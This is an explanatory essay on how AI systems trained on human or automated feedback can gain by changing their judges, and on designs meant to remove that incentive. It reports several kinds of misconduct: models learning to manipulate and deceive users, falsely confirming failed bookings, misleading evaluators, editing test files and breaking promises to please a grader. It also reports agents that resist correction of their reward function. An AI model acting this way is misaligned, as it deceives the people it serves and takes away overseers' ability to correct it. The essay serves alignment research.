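# Scoring an AI by the judgments people held before it influenced them

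## What does it mean to score an AI by a judgment it has not influenced?

Many AI systems learn from human approval. People rate what a system does, and training makes highly rated behavior more common. A system can earn a better rating by doing something people already approve of or by changing what they approve of. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues give the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are and learns to do whatever raises the satisfaction they report. The assistant may learn to make its user easier to satisfy, for instance by encouraging a habit of giving high ratings or by fostering simple tastes that are easy to cater to.

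One family of designs tries to remove this second route by changing whose judgment counts. These designs score the AI by a pre-influence judgment, meaning the person's evaluation as it stood, or would have stood, before the AI's actions could affect it. If later changes in the person don't count toward the score, the AI should have nothing to gain by causing them. That reasoning is only partly right. The designs also have a drawback, because they ignore changes of mind that people make for good reasons as well as bad ones.

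### Rewards, policies and horizons

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving numerical scores. A reward function assigns a score to what the AI does or brings about. A policy is the AI's rule for choosing an action in each situation. Training searches for a policy that collects as much total reward as possible over some number of future steps, called the horizon. An AI with a horizon of one is myopic, meaning that it picks whatever scores best now and ignores everything that follows.

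For most things people want from an AI, nobody can write down a reward function, so developers learn one from human ratings. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic version of this method, known as RLHF, in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow users' requests. They then collect data on which responses people prefer and use it to train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, the language model produces responses, the reward model rates them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes the highly rated ones more likely. RLHF became famous with ChatGPT and is now one of several stages in what developers call post-training.

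The recipe takes the person's preferences as given. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that most work on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people want) makes the same assumption. They contrast it with a large body of research in psychology and economics in which preferences vary with age, hunger and the wording of a question, and in which people partly form their preferences through the tools they use. The assumption is harmful mainly because AI systems affect the people who score them, and training can teach the systems to exploit this. When Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on feedback from simulated users, the models reliably learned manipulation and deception.

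### Ability, incentive and side effect

An AI may be able to change a person's mind, it may gain from changing it, and it may change it without gaining anything. People who discuss manipulation often conflate these three possibilities, but the designs covered here address only the gain.

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, separate an AI's ability to cause an event from its incentive to do so. On their definition, an AI has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it both can cause the event and would observe a higher reward as a result. They study reward tampering, which means raising one's score by interfering with the process that produces it instead of doing the intended task. When that process depends on a person's judgment, changing the person's mind can be a form of tampering. Uesato and colleagues argue for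 working on the incentive because ability grows as AI systems improve, so a system too weak to tamper today may face the same incentive later, when it is strong enough to act on it.

A causal influence diagram can show this distinction. It is a graph of decisions, events and scores whose arrows show what can affect what. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) includes one for a system that recommends posts and collects clicks. One arrow runs directly from the posts to the clicks, because people click on what interests them. A second path runs from the posts to the user's opinions and then to the clicks, because a user with polarized views may click more predictably. The designers want the system to get clicks through the first path and not the second. An incentive to control the opinions can exist only if a path leads from the decision through the opinions to the score.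 Scoring the system by a judgment the user held before it influenced them is an attempt to remove the last arrow in that path, so that the opinions the user ends up with no longer affect the score.

The posts may still change people's opinions as a side effect. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, therefore distinguish an AI with no incentive to influence a person from one that tries not to influence them, and from one that tries to keep them as they are. Removing the incentive makes people safe only if actions taken without it are unlikely to do harm, a condition they call stability. They compare this to a puzzle box that comes apart when pressed in the right spots but survives any amount of fumbling. They hypothesize that political beliefs might be like this. Proving that a given part of a person's mind is stable remains, in their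 words, "an open challenge".

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the incentive with a small numerical example. At each step, an AI can take one of two actions. It can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or it can do nothing, which returns him to his natural state or leaves him in it.

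Natural Bob gives "do nothing" a score of +10 and "show conspiracies" a score of −100, while influenced Bob gives them −100 and +100 respectively. Each version of Bob has a view about every situation, including those in which he has become the other version. For example, natural Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories even if he later comes to believe them.

Bob starts out natural, and the AI plans three steps ahead. The outcome depends on which Bob keeps the score.

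| Plan | Each step scored by Bob as he is at that step | Every step scored by Bob as he was at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracies three times | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | −100 − 100 − 100 = −300 |
| Do nothing three times | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 | 10 + 10 + 10 = 30 |

When Bob scores each step as it happens, the AI loses 100 points for the first conspiracy theory, because Bob has not yet been influenced when he scores it. After that, the influenced Bob gives the AI 100 points a step, so the plan that changes him beats the plan that doesn't by 100 points to 30. If every step is scored using Bob's starting preferences, the plan that changes him loses by 330 points.

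Under step-by-step scoring, whether the AI influences Bob also depends on the horizon. Over two steps, constant influence scores −100 + 100 = 0 and doing nothing scores 20, so the AI leaves Bob alone. Over *H* steps, influence scores 100(*H* − 2) and doing nothing scores 10*H*, so influence wins from three steps onward. A stronger initial dislike only delays this. If natural Bob scored the conspiracy theories at −300, influence would win from five steps onward. Under scoring by initial Bob, influence never wins, because each further step of it adds another −100.

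Carroll and colleagues invented the numbers, choosing values that a person in each state might plausibly report. A defender of step-by-step scoring could reply that if the numbers are right, turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist really is best for him overall. That reply depends on two assumptions, both of which philosophers dispute: that a person's good over time is the sum of the good at each moment, and that 100 points from one version of Bob are worth as much as 100 points from the other. Letting natural Bob raise his objection until it outweighed the later gains wouldn't help, because influenced Bob could raise his own figures in response, and neither would have a reason to stop. Scoring by initial Bob avoids comparing the two selves because it uses only his judgments, which gives the other self no say.

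### The general model

Carroll and colleagues generalize the example into what they call a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. An ordinary Markov decision process is the standard model of step-by-step choice. It consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, a rule for how each action changes the situation, and one reward function. A DR-MDP adds the person. It includes a set of cognitive states the person can be in, a separate reward function for each of them, and a rule by which the AI's action can change the person as well as the situation. In notation it is the tuple

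$$\langle \mathcal{S}, \Theta, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, R_\theta \rangle$$

where $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of situations, $\Theta$ the set of cognitive states, $\mathcal{A}$ the set of actions, $\mathcal{T}$ the rule for change and $R_\theta$ the reward function of a person in cognitive state $\theta$. A cognitive state covers anything that affects how the person evaluates what the AI does, which takes in beliefs and moods as well as preferences. Bob has two such states, and his outside situation never changes.

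The two ways of scoring Bob are two objectives in this model. Real-time reward scores each step by the person's preferences at that step:

$$U_{\text{RT}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_t}(x_t)$$

Initial reward scores every step by the preferences the person had at the start:

$$U_{\text{IR}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(x_t)$$

*H* is the horizon, $\theta_t$ is the person's cognitive state at step *t*, counting from zero, and $x_t$ consists of the situation at that step, the AI's action and the resulting situation. The formulas differ only in that one uses $\theta_t$ where the other uses $\theta_0$, and nothing in the model determines which is correct. In Bob's case, no policy is best according to both of his possible selves, and whoever builds the AI has to choose whose view will count. Carroll and colleagues call this lack of a mutually best policy normative ambiguity.

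### Four ways to choose the judge

The judgment a person held at the start is only one example of a judgment the AI has not influenced. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the options with an envelope that contains the AI's reward function. The AI cannot affect the contents if someone wrote them an hour ago, but it can write its own if someone is due to write them an hour from now. The AI could also be told to follow whatever someone would have written an hour from now if nobody had turned it on. It can still tamper with the real envelope, but it gains nothing by doing so, because a forged message is no evidence of what the person would have written.

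Researchers have worked out four main versions of the idea. In the first, which Everitt and colleagues analyze in their work on reward tampering, the AI plans with the reward function in force at the time. In the second, Uesato and colleagues separate the action that a person rates from the action the AI carries out. The third uses the initial reward. The fourth uses the judgment people would have made without the AI's influence, and Farquhar and colleagues develop a form of it. This version needs a baseline for what would have happened without the AI, usually the inaction policy, under which the AI does nothing.

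| Judge | What produces the score | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The reward function in force at planning time (current-reward-function optimization) | Today's reward function scores every future outcome in the plan, whatever that function may later become | The scoring rule within one plan; the next plan may use a new rule |
| Approval separated from the executed action (decoupled approval) | A person rates an action that the AI sampled independently of the one it carried out | The independence of the two samples; the person's views may move |
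| The person's initial preferences (initial reward) | The person as they were at the start scores every step | One set of preferences, from one date |
| The preferences the person would have had without the AI | The person as they would have been at each step under the inaction policy scores that step | The path the person's preferences would have taken anyway |

All four designs favor doing nothing while Bob is in his natural state, but they differ once he has changed. Suppose a friend, not the AI, talks Bob into conspiracy theories after the first step. An AI that scores by his initial preferences keeps using natural Bob's numbers. The other three designs switch to the new numbers, each for a different reason. One bases its next plan on the reward function now in force. Another has its sampled actions rated by Bob, who is now a conspiracy theorist. The third uses the preferences Bob would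 have without the AI, and the friend would have persuaded him either way.

If the AI caused the same change by accident, its score would be unaffected under initial reward or the without-the-AI judge, but would reflect the change under planning with the current reward function or decoupled approval. The latter two protect the score only from the AI's current choice, not from the effects of its earlier choices. "Not influenced" is therefore stricter in some of these designs than in others.

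### Two tests

Each design faces two questions. The first is whether it removes the incentive to influence the person, which depends partly on how strictly one defines an incentive. In the narrow sense, used in the diagrams, the AI has an incentive to change the person if doing so is a means to a higher score. Carroll and colleagues use a wider sense, in which an objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would have under the inaction policy. The wider sense includes side effects, so a design can remove the incentive in the narrow sense but not in the wide one. For example, an AI rewarded purely for acting at random would show Bob conspiracy theories about half the time and so change him, even though its score didn't depend on his views. Initial reward has a further problem if Bob is already a conspiracy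 theorist on the first day, because the AI then scores best by keeping him one.

The design can also prevent changes that a person would later endorse. Carroll and colleagues use Bob's payoffs in a different story, in which Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100. Energized Diana scores it at +100 and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired and would object. An AI that scores by tired Diana's judgment leaves her on the couch, by the same arithmetic that protects Bob. Many people would call her change of mind legitimate, meaning that it came about in an acceptable way, but not his. The two cases are mathematically identical, so any distinction between them has to rest on something other than the numbers.

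## Do present training methods reward an AI for changing its judges?

Developers who train an AI on human feedback rarely decide which version of a person should count if that person's views change. In practice, that depends on when they collect the feedback. Carroll and colleagues worked out which version several common training methods use. Some of these methods do reward an AI for changing people, at least in theory. Experiments have only partly answered whether AI systems learn to do so.

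### Whose judgment common methods use

Recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos a person sees, usually treat clicks and other engagement as reward. Each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over many steps is therefore, in effect, maximizing real-time reward.

Chatbot ratings come later in the process. In standard RLHF, an annotator reads two or more complete replies and then picks the better one. If a reply changes the annotator's mind along the way, the changed annotator does the rating. Carroll and colleagues liken this to a final-reward objective, which scores every step by the preferences the person ends up with:

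$$U_{\text{FR}} = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(x_t)$$

Here $\theta_H$ is the person's cognitive state after the last step. The comparison treats one reply as a long series of steps, each a word or part of a word that may shift the annotator a little. Carroll and colleagues concede that this stretches the idea of a preference change. But it fits the observation that flattery, an authoritative tone and the omission of awkward facts can all improve a rating.

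Developers can also train a reward model once and then optimize an AI against it over long simulated conversations. If people's preferences don't change while developers gather the data, this resembles initial reward. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot that learns what a man named Charlie wants while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would keep encouraging those patterns even if Charlie was bound to question them later. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) describes a similar mismatch in language models generally: developers learn preferences from datasets fixed at particular times, while users' needs keep changing.

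Bob's scores show how much the choice matters. He starts in his natural state. In each cell below, the first number is the score for showing him conspiracy theories at every step, and the second is the score for doing nothing.

| Training method | Judge it resembles | One step | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender trained on engagement over many steps | Bob as he is at each step (real-time reward) | −100 against 10 | 100 against 30 |
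| Chatbot trained on ratings given after the reply | Bob as he is at the end (final reward) | 100 against 10 | 300 against 30 |
| Reward model learned once, then optimized | Bob as he was at the start (initial reward) | −100 against 10 | −300 against 30 |

Final reward is the worst of these for Bob. A single conspiracy theory converts him before he gives his rating, so his original objection never counts.

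Whether a training method counts as myopic depends partly on what one calls a step. If a step is a whole reply, standard RLHF looks myopic, because it optimizes only the next reply, not the rest of the conversation. Most recommenders in use in 2024, when Carroll and colleagues wrote, were also myopic, though interest in longer horizons was growing.

The mapping also rests on three idealizations. What the AI can observe, such as a user's past clicks or messages, must reveal the user's cognitive state. People in the same cognitive state must respond to the AI, and change, in the same way. Training must cover the range of people and situations the AI will meet in use. Real systems are unlikely to meet these conditions fully. When they don't, the learned reward function is a mixture of many people's judgments at many different moments, and it may not match any state a real person could be in.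 Carroll and colleagues regard their mapping as the favorable case, because nobody chose how such a mixture weighs those judgments against each other, and an AI that maximizes it can still gain by influencing people. The mapping is still an analogy, more useful for seeing what could go wrong with a type of training than for determining what any particular product maximizes.

The AI's incentive also depends on who gives the rating. When a paid annotator rates a conversation between the AI and a user, the AI gains directly by influencing the annotator, and gains by influencing the user only if that raises the annotator's rating. Users are the judges only when they rate their own conversations.

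### Long horizons, short horizons and clickbait

Carroll and colleagues prove that under real-time reward, in a simplified setting, every optimal policy changes the person's cognitive state once the horizon is long enough. The setting has finitely many situations and actions and no randomness. The person has only two possible cognitive states. One action, available in a situation the AI can reach, moves the person from the original state to the other, and nothing can move them back. The theorem also requires that, averaged over an unlimited future, the AI can get more reward per step from the changed person than it could ever get from the unchanged one.

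The AI loses points once, while changing the person, and gains points at every later step. If it loses $C$ points in total and the changed person then yields $g$ more points per step, influence gives a higher total score when the horizon is longer than about $C/g$ steps. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob's case, because he recovers whenever the AI does nothing, but the same arithmetic applies to him.

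The theorem has limits. It assumes that the changed person is easier to please, and it doesn't apply where that is false. It also covers changes that people welcome, like Diana's new enthusiasm for exercise. And it concerns optimal policies, which training may never find.

Keeping the planning horizon short helps in some cases. An AI that plans five steps ahead cannot learn, during training, a form of influence that takes ten. Other kinds of influence remain possible but are no longer worthwhile, such as converting Bob when the horizon is two steps. However, a short horizon also hides any harm that shows up later.

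Carroll and colleagues illustrate the last effect with clickbait. A misleading headline gets more engagement now but leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later engagement. Suppose a trusting user gives clickbait 12 points and an honest recommendation 10, while a disillusioned user gives them 6 and 5. A recommender with a horizon of one always picks clickbait, because it scores higher whether or not the user is disillusioned. With a horizon of two, it would compare totals for a user who starts out trusting, and choosing clickbait twice gives 18 points while choosing honest recommendations twice gives 20. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

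The clickbait recommender has an incentive for influence only in the wide sense, since it gains nothing from the user's disillusionment. But a chatbot that people rate after its reply can raise its score by changing the rater before they give the rating, even if its horizon is a single reply. A myopic AI can therefore do harm by ignoring its effects on people, and it can also benefit from those effects.

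### What models learn from simulated users

An experiment can show that an AI gets higher ratings when it influences its raters, that a model has learned to exploit this, or that a person's judgment has really changed. Each of the four main studies covers part of this sequence.

Earlier work with simulated recommenders had found incentives to shift users' preferences. In 2024, Williams and Carroll tested what a language model would learn from user ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round, they collected thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the users, then trained the model on those ratings. Harmful behavior emerged within a few rounds and grew more extreme as training went on.

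Most of what the model learned did not require it to change anybody's preferences. In one setting, users already wanted encouragement to take drugs or commit theft, and they gave good ratings to a chatbot that provided it. In another, a booking tool failed where the user could not see it, and the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through. Those users still wanted the same ticket but falsely believed they had it.

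One setting comes closer to changing the judge. Simulated users asked whether they should try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience, which could lead them to rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead, so it raised its score by changing the people who scored it. But Williams and Carroll wrote that response into the simulated users, and they call the setup unrealistic. The experiment is good evidence that training can find a way to raise scores by changing the judges when one exists, but it doesn't show how often real people would respond like the simulated users.

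This matters even if few users are vulnerable. When only 2% of the users in the therapy-like setting rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to recognize them and behaved properly with everyone else. User ratings are riskier than annotator ratings in this respect, because users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators tend to share.

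The obvious safeguards did not work well. Mixing in safety data had little effect on the harmful therapy advice, even when it made up 75% of the training set. Williams and Carroll also had a second language model screen out harmful conversations before training. That stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but it then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination. When they tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harm did not rise clearly above the level seen with one or two steps, so the experiment does not test the theorem about long horizons.

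### Misled evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had real people evaluate two models before and after RLHF, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. For the questions, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. For the programs, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether the code worked. The programming model was rewarded for passing the two simplest tests for each problem and never trained on human ratings. Wen and colleagues chose those tests to imitate how their evaluators checked code.

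After RLHF, evaluators approved the models' output more often, although it was hardly more correct. They also accepted more wrong answers:

| Task and training reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

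Evaluators' comments suggested some reasons. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the tests evaluators thought to write.

Doubts about these numbers are now serious enough that it would be unwise to rely on them. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They fixed the problems in one experiment, reran it and found no support for the original conclusion. They do not dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they question whether this experiment shows it happening under ordinary training.

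Even if the figures were sound, they would show that the evaluators made mistakes, not that their preferences changed. Wen and colleagues paid evaluators more for correct judgments, and nothing suggests that the evaluators stopped wanting correct answers. A sceptic can also argue that in the failed booking, and in many cases of flattery and false confidence, the person rated the output wrongly but still wanted what they had wanted before.

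This reply has merit, which the formal model tends to obscure. Because a DR-MDP treats beliefs as part of a cognitive state, a user who wrongly thinks the booking succeeded counts as a changed judge. But correcting a false belief requires a different remedy from correcting a changed preference. Going back to the user's original preferences would not expose the failed booking, because the same screen would have fooled the original user too. That user needs to see what the tool did. But rating errors do not explain the setting in which users took up smoking. Those users accurately reported a good experience, and they had it because the chatbot had steered them.

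### How real users rate Claude

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, by whether they could lead a user to form distorted beliefs, leave a value judgment to the AI, or act against their own values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

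Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to interactions with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds. If developers trained directly on these ratings, they would reward the behavior.

Some users' beliefs also appear to have changed. In one group of about fifty cases, users came to accept elaborate conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed, with remarks such as "you've opened my eyes". Many appeared to act on these beliefs by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages, and most expressed no regret. Ratings were also above average for interactions in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. They were well below average when users had acted against their values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had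 drafted and then feeling that it wasn't really from them. Those users often noticed the problem before they rated the interaction, which is one argument for collecting feedback in hindsight.

Bob would rate in the same way, approving of the conspiracy theories once he believed them. But the data do not establish that the change of belief caused the good rating. People who enjoy being agreed with may give more thumbs-up whether or not their beliefs change. Rating error could explain the result here too, since a user who doesn't notice a falsehood has no reason to mark it down. The ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues also saw only single conversations and could not follow people over time.

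Training rewards differ from raw user ratings, so Sharma and colleagues tested whether a preference model also favors disempowering replies. The model was trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it serves the same role as the reward model in RLHF. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used the preference model to choose among them. Selecting more strongly for replies the model scored highly neither clearly raised nor clearly lowered the share of disempowering ones. The model therefore mostly lacked the bias toward such replies found in users' thumbs-up ratings, but it didn't favor avoiding them either. The prompts were artificial and the automated grader was noisy, so the test could have missed a small effect.

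### Models that follow their grader

In much current training, the judge is an automated grader rather than a person. A coding model, for example, may earn its reward by writing a program that passes a set of tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether such training teaches a model to do whatever it believes the grader will reward.

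They changed that belief and observed the effect. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. They needed to contrast the grader with another authority because a model that learns only what the grader likes may infer that users like it too. As a check, they applied the method to models they had trained to please a known authority, and it usually identified that authority.

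Højmark and colleagues applied the method to several stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and could finish its coding task only by breaking the promise. A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap also grew in a second test, which tempted the model to falsify a report, and on average across 14 coding evaluations that measured only harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Results for conflicts between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed much less over the run.

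In this learned behavior, the model follows its judge rather than changing it. A model that tracks its grader's preferences this closely may have a reason to alter them wherever that is easier than satisfying them, though the o3 tests did not offer the model that option. The evidence on growth comes from a single training run and mostly from short tasks. The invented documents may also have had unintended effects. At the early stage, both sets of documents lowered promise-breaking below its original level, probably by drawing attention to honesty, so the gap between the two copies is more informative than either figure alone.

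Højmark and colleagues also examined two models that did change their judge. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks and rewarded any solution that passed the tests. Both models learned to edit the test files, which is a clear case of reward tampering, although the judge was a file rather than a person. After this training they also followed the grader's supposed preferences more closely. On one measure of coding style, the average shift toward those preferences rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. A developer can prevent a model from editing test files, but can't prevent it from influencing the opinions of a user it is talking to.

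## How does an agent behave if it plans with the reward function it has now?

Developers can lock the test files that decide a coding model's reward, but Everitt and colleagues expect a sufficiently capable system to find a way around most locks. Current-reward-function optimization instead removes what the system would gain by changing its reward function. The agent predicts where each plan would lead and scores every outcome with the reward function it has when it plans. A plan to install a function that gives higher scores therefore gets no credit for those higher scores.

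Whether the agent protects its reward function depends on a further design choice. One version protects its current function, even from its own developers. Another has no reason to protect or change the function, so developers can correct it.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

The idea comes from research on programs that can change their own code. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with one part that acts in the world and another that searches for mathematical proofs. The program may replace any of its code, including the proof searcher, once it has proved that the replacement gives higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. Utility is typically the total reward expected over the rest of the program's life. The program can also replace its utility function, but only if it proves that the new function is better according to the old one. A function that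 gives everything the maximum score would normally fail this test, because a program using it would have no reason to keep doing what the old function rewards.

Under this rule, an agent may still change itself drastically. Schmidhuber notes that in some environments the best course is to repeat one rewarding action forever, and there the machine may delete most of its software. Orseau and Ring (2011) introduced a related thought experiment in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*. As the LessWrong forum entry *Simpleton Gambit* describes it, the agent is offered an extremely high reward for making itself unable to do anything afterwards except some default action. An agent that maximizes utility accepts. An agent that scores the future by its present function therefore has a reason to stay as it is only while that function favors staying.

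Also in 2011, Daniel Dewey described an agent he called an observation-utility maximizer. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains that an ordinary reinforcement learning agent treats its reward function as a black box and tries to predict its output. Dewey's agent instead applies a utility function to the futures it predicts. The two agents differ when a plan would break the reward function. The ordinary agent predicts a high reward and counts that as success, while Dewey's agent applies the unbroken function to the predicted future and finds the task undone. According to the paper, a capable reinforcement learning agent keeps working against each attempt to stop it from seizing its reward signal, and the problem vanishes when designers switch to Dewey's kind of agent.

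Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proved that an agent will not choose to change its utility function if it looks ahead and judges the possible changes with its present one. The proof relies on a tie-breaking rule, under which the agent modifies itself only if it strictly gains.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) dropped that rule and compared three kinds of agent. Its example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward between 0 and 1, depending on whether its moves are legal and who wins. Because of a bug, the agent can also submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

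A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the utility function it will have at that step, so it submits the command. In the model, each step counts γ times as much as the one before, where γ is below 1. The highest possible total is therefore 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9. The command gives the agent this total even if it never makes a good chess move.

An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its present reward function but assumes its present policy will still choose its later moves. It calculates that submitting the command makes no difference, so it may do so by accident. A *realistic* agent also scores the future with its present function, but it correctly predicts that its altered self would have no reason to play well, so it doesn't submit the command.

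Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later switches to is also optimal by the original utility function in every situation the agent actually reaches. This holds however the agent breaks ties between optimal policies. They admit that this good performance is "nearly tautological", since they measure performance by the same quantity that the agent maximizes. Their results about the other two agents are more informative, because the definitions of those agents allow arbitrarily bad behavior.

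A serious drawback of the realistic agent is that it will resist correction if its designers gave it the wrong utility function. If they meant the function to improve as the agent learned, the agent will also have an incentive to turn itself into one that doesn't learn.

### Which path to the score disappears

The later work on reward tampering covers changes made by users as well as by the agent. Let $S_t$ be the state of the world at step *t*, and let $\Theta_t$ be the reward function in force at that step. This capital $\Theta$ stands for a rule stored in a computer, unlike the small $\theta$ of the DR-MDP, which stands for a person's cognitive state. A standard reinforcement learning agent that plans at step *k*, with *m* as the last step, maximizes the expected value of

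$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_t)$$

An agent that plans with its current reward function maximizes the expected value of

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

Only the subscript of $\Theta$ changes, from the step being scored to the step at which the agent plans, *k*. At the next step, *k* goes up by one and the agent plans again with whatever function it has by then, so a correction takes effect at once.

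A causal influence diagram shows what the new subscript does. Squares represent the agent's decisions, diamonds its scores and circles everything else. Solid arrows show possible effects, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent knows when it decides.

As with the recommender's clicks, the agent can gain by influencing something only if that thing lies on a path from a decision to a score. If every path from it to a score runs through the agent's later decisions, the only possible gain is better information for those decisions. The method can rule out an incentive but can't prove one exists, because an arrow shows only a possible effect. For example, an agent whose reward function already gives every state the maximum has nothing to gain by tampering, even though the diagram has the same arrows.

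Suppose the agent makes two decisions, $A_1$ and $A_2$. For a standard agent, two paths lead from the first decision to the score at step 2:

$$A_1 \rightarrow S_2 \rightarrow R_2$$

$$A_1 \rightarrow \Theta_2 \rightarrow R_2$$

The agent can earn reward along the upper path by changing the world, which is what its designers want, or along the lower path by changing the reward function. If the agent plans with $\Theta_1$, an arrow from $\Theta_1$ to $R_2$ replaces the one from $\Theta_2$. Only the upper path then remains, because the agent can't affect $\Theta_1$, which was in force before it made any decision.

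A longer path may survive:

$$A_1 \rightarrow \Theta_2 \rightarrow A_2 \rightarrow S_3 \rightarrow R_3$$

Here the first decision changes the reward function from $\Theta_1$ to $\Theta_2$, $\Theta_2$ guides the second decision, and that decision changes the world. The agent still scores the result with $\Theta_1$, so it gains nothing from the scores $\Theta_2$ would give, but it can gain or lose from what it will do under $\Theta_2$. Whether this path exists depends on how the agent predicts its own later decisions.

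### Guarding the function or ignoring the change

An agent that always uses its latest reward function can undo its own work. It may spend several steps pushing rocks into a goal area and then, after a correction to its reward function, push them out again to make room for diamonds. This is called time inconsistency. Everitt and colleagues call an agent TI-considering if it takes such reversals into account when planning and TI-ignoring if it doesn't.

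A TI-considering agent, called the realistic agent in 2016, plans backward. It works out what it would do at the last step, in every possible state and with every reward function it might have by then. It takes those choices as given when it works out the step before, and so on back to the present. Its plans therefore account for how a changed function would affect its later behavior, and the long path stays in the diagram. The agent does best by its present function if it still acts on that function later, so it has a reason to preserve it. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that intelligent systems in general would have such a reason. A developer who wants to correct the function is then an obstacle.

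A TI-ignoring agent plans more simply, without predicting its future reward functions. For each possible policy, it predicts the states that would follow if it kept to that policy until the end, and adds up their scores under the present function. It then takes the first action of the best policy. Its diagram has no arrow from $\Theta_2$ to $A_2$, so the long path disappears too, and the agent has no reason to influence the function in either direction. Its later actions will follow whatever function is in force by then, so its plans are wrong about its own future whenever the function changes, and it accepts correction because of this error.

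The TI-ignoring agent values the future in the same way as the ignorant agent of 2016. Everitt, Filan and colleagues treated that agent's indifference as a fault, because it might wreck its own circuitry without counting that as a loss. In the later work, the same indifference is an advantage because the agent doesn't resist its users. Everitt and colleagues leave the designer to decide whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it.

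Everitt and colleagues cite analyses suggesting that Q-learning may be naturally TI-ignoring and some variants of SARSA naturally TI-considering. Q-learning values an action by assuming that the agent will next take the action with the highest current estimate. SARSA uses the action that is actually taken next, so outside interference can affect its estimates. A developer who uses a standard learning algorithm could therefore end up with one type of agent without having chosen it.

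### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues compare the agents in a small grid. The agent moves rocks and diamonds by walking into them, and part of the grid is a goal area. At each step its reward is

$$R_t = \Theta_{\text{diamond},t} \cdot (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock},t} \cdot (\text{rocks in the goal area})$$

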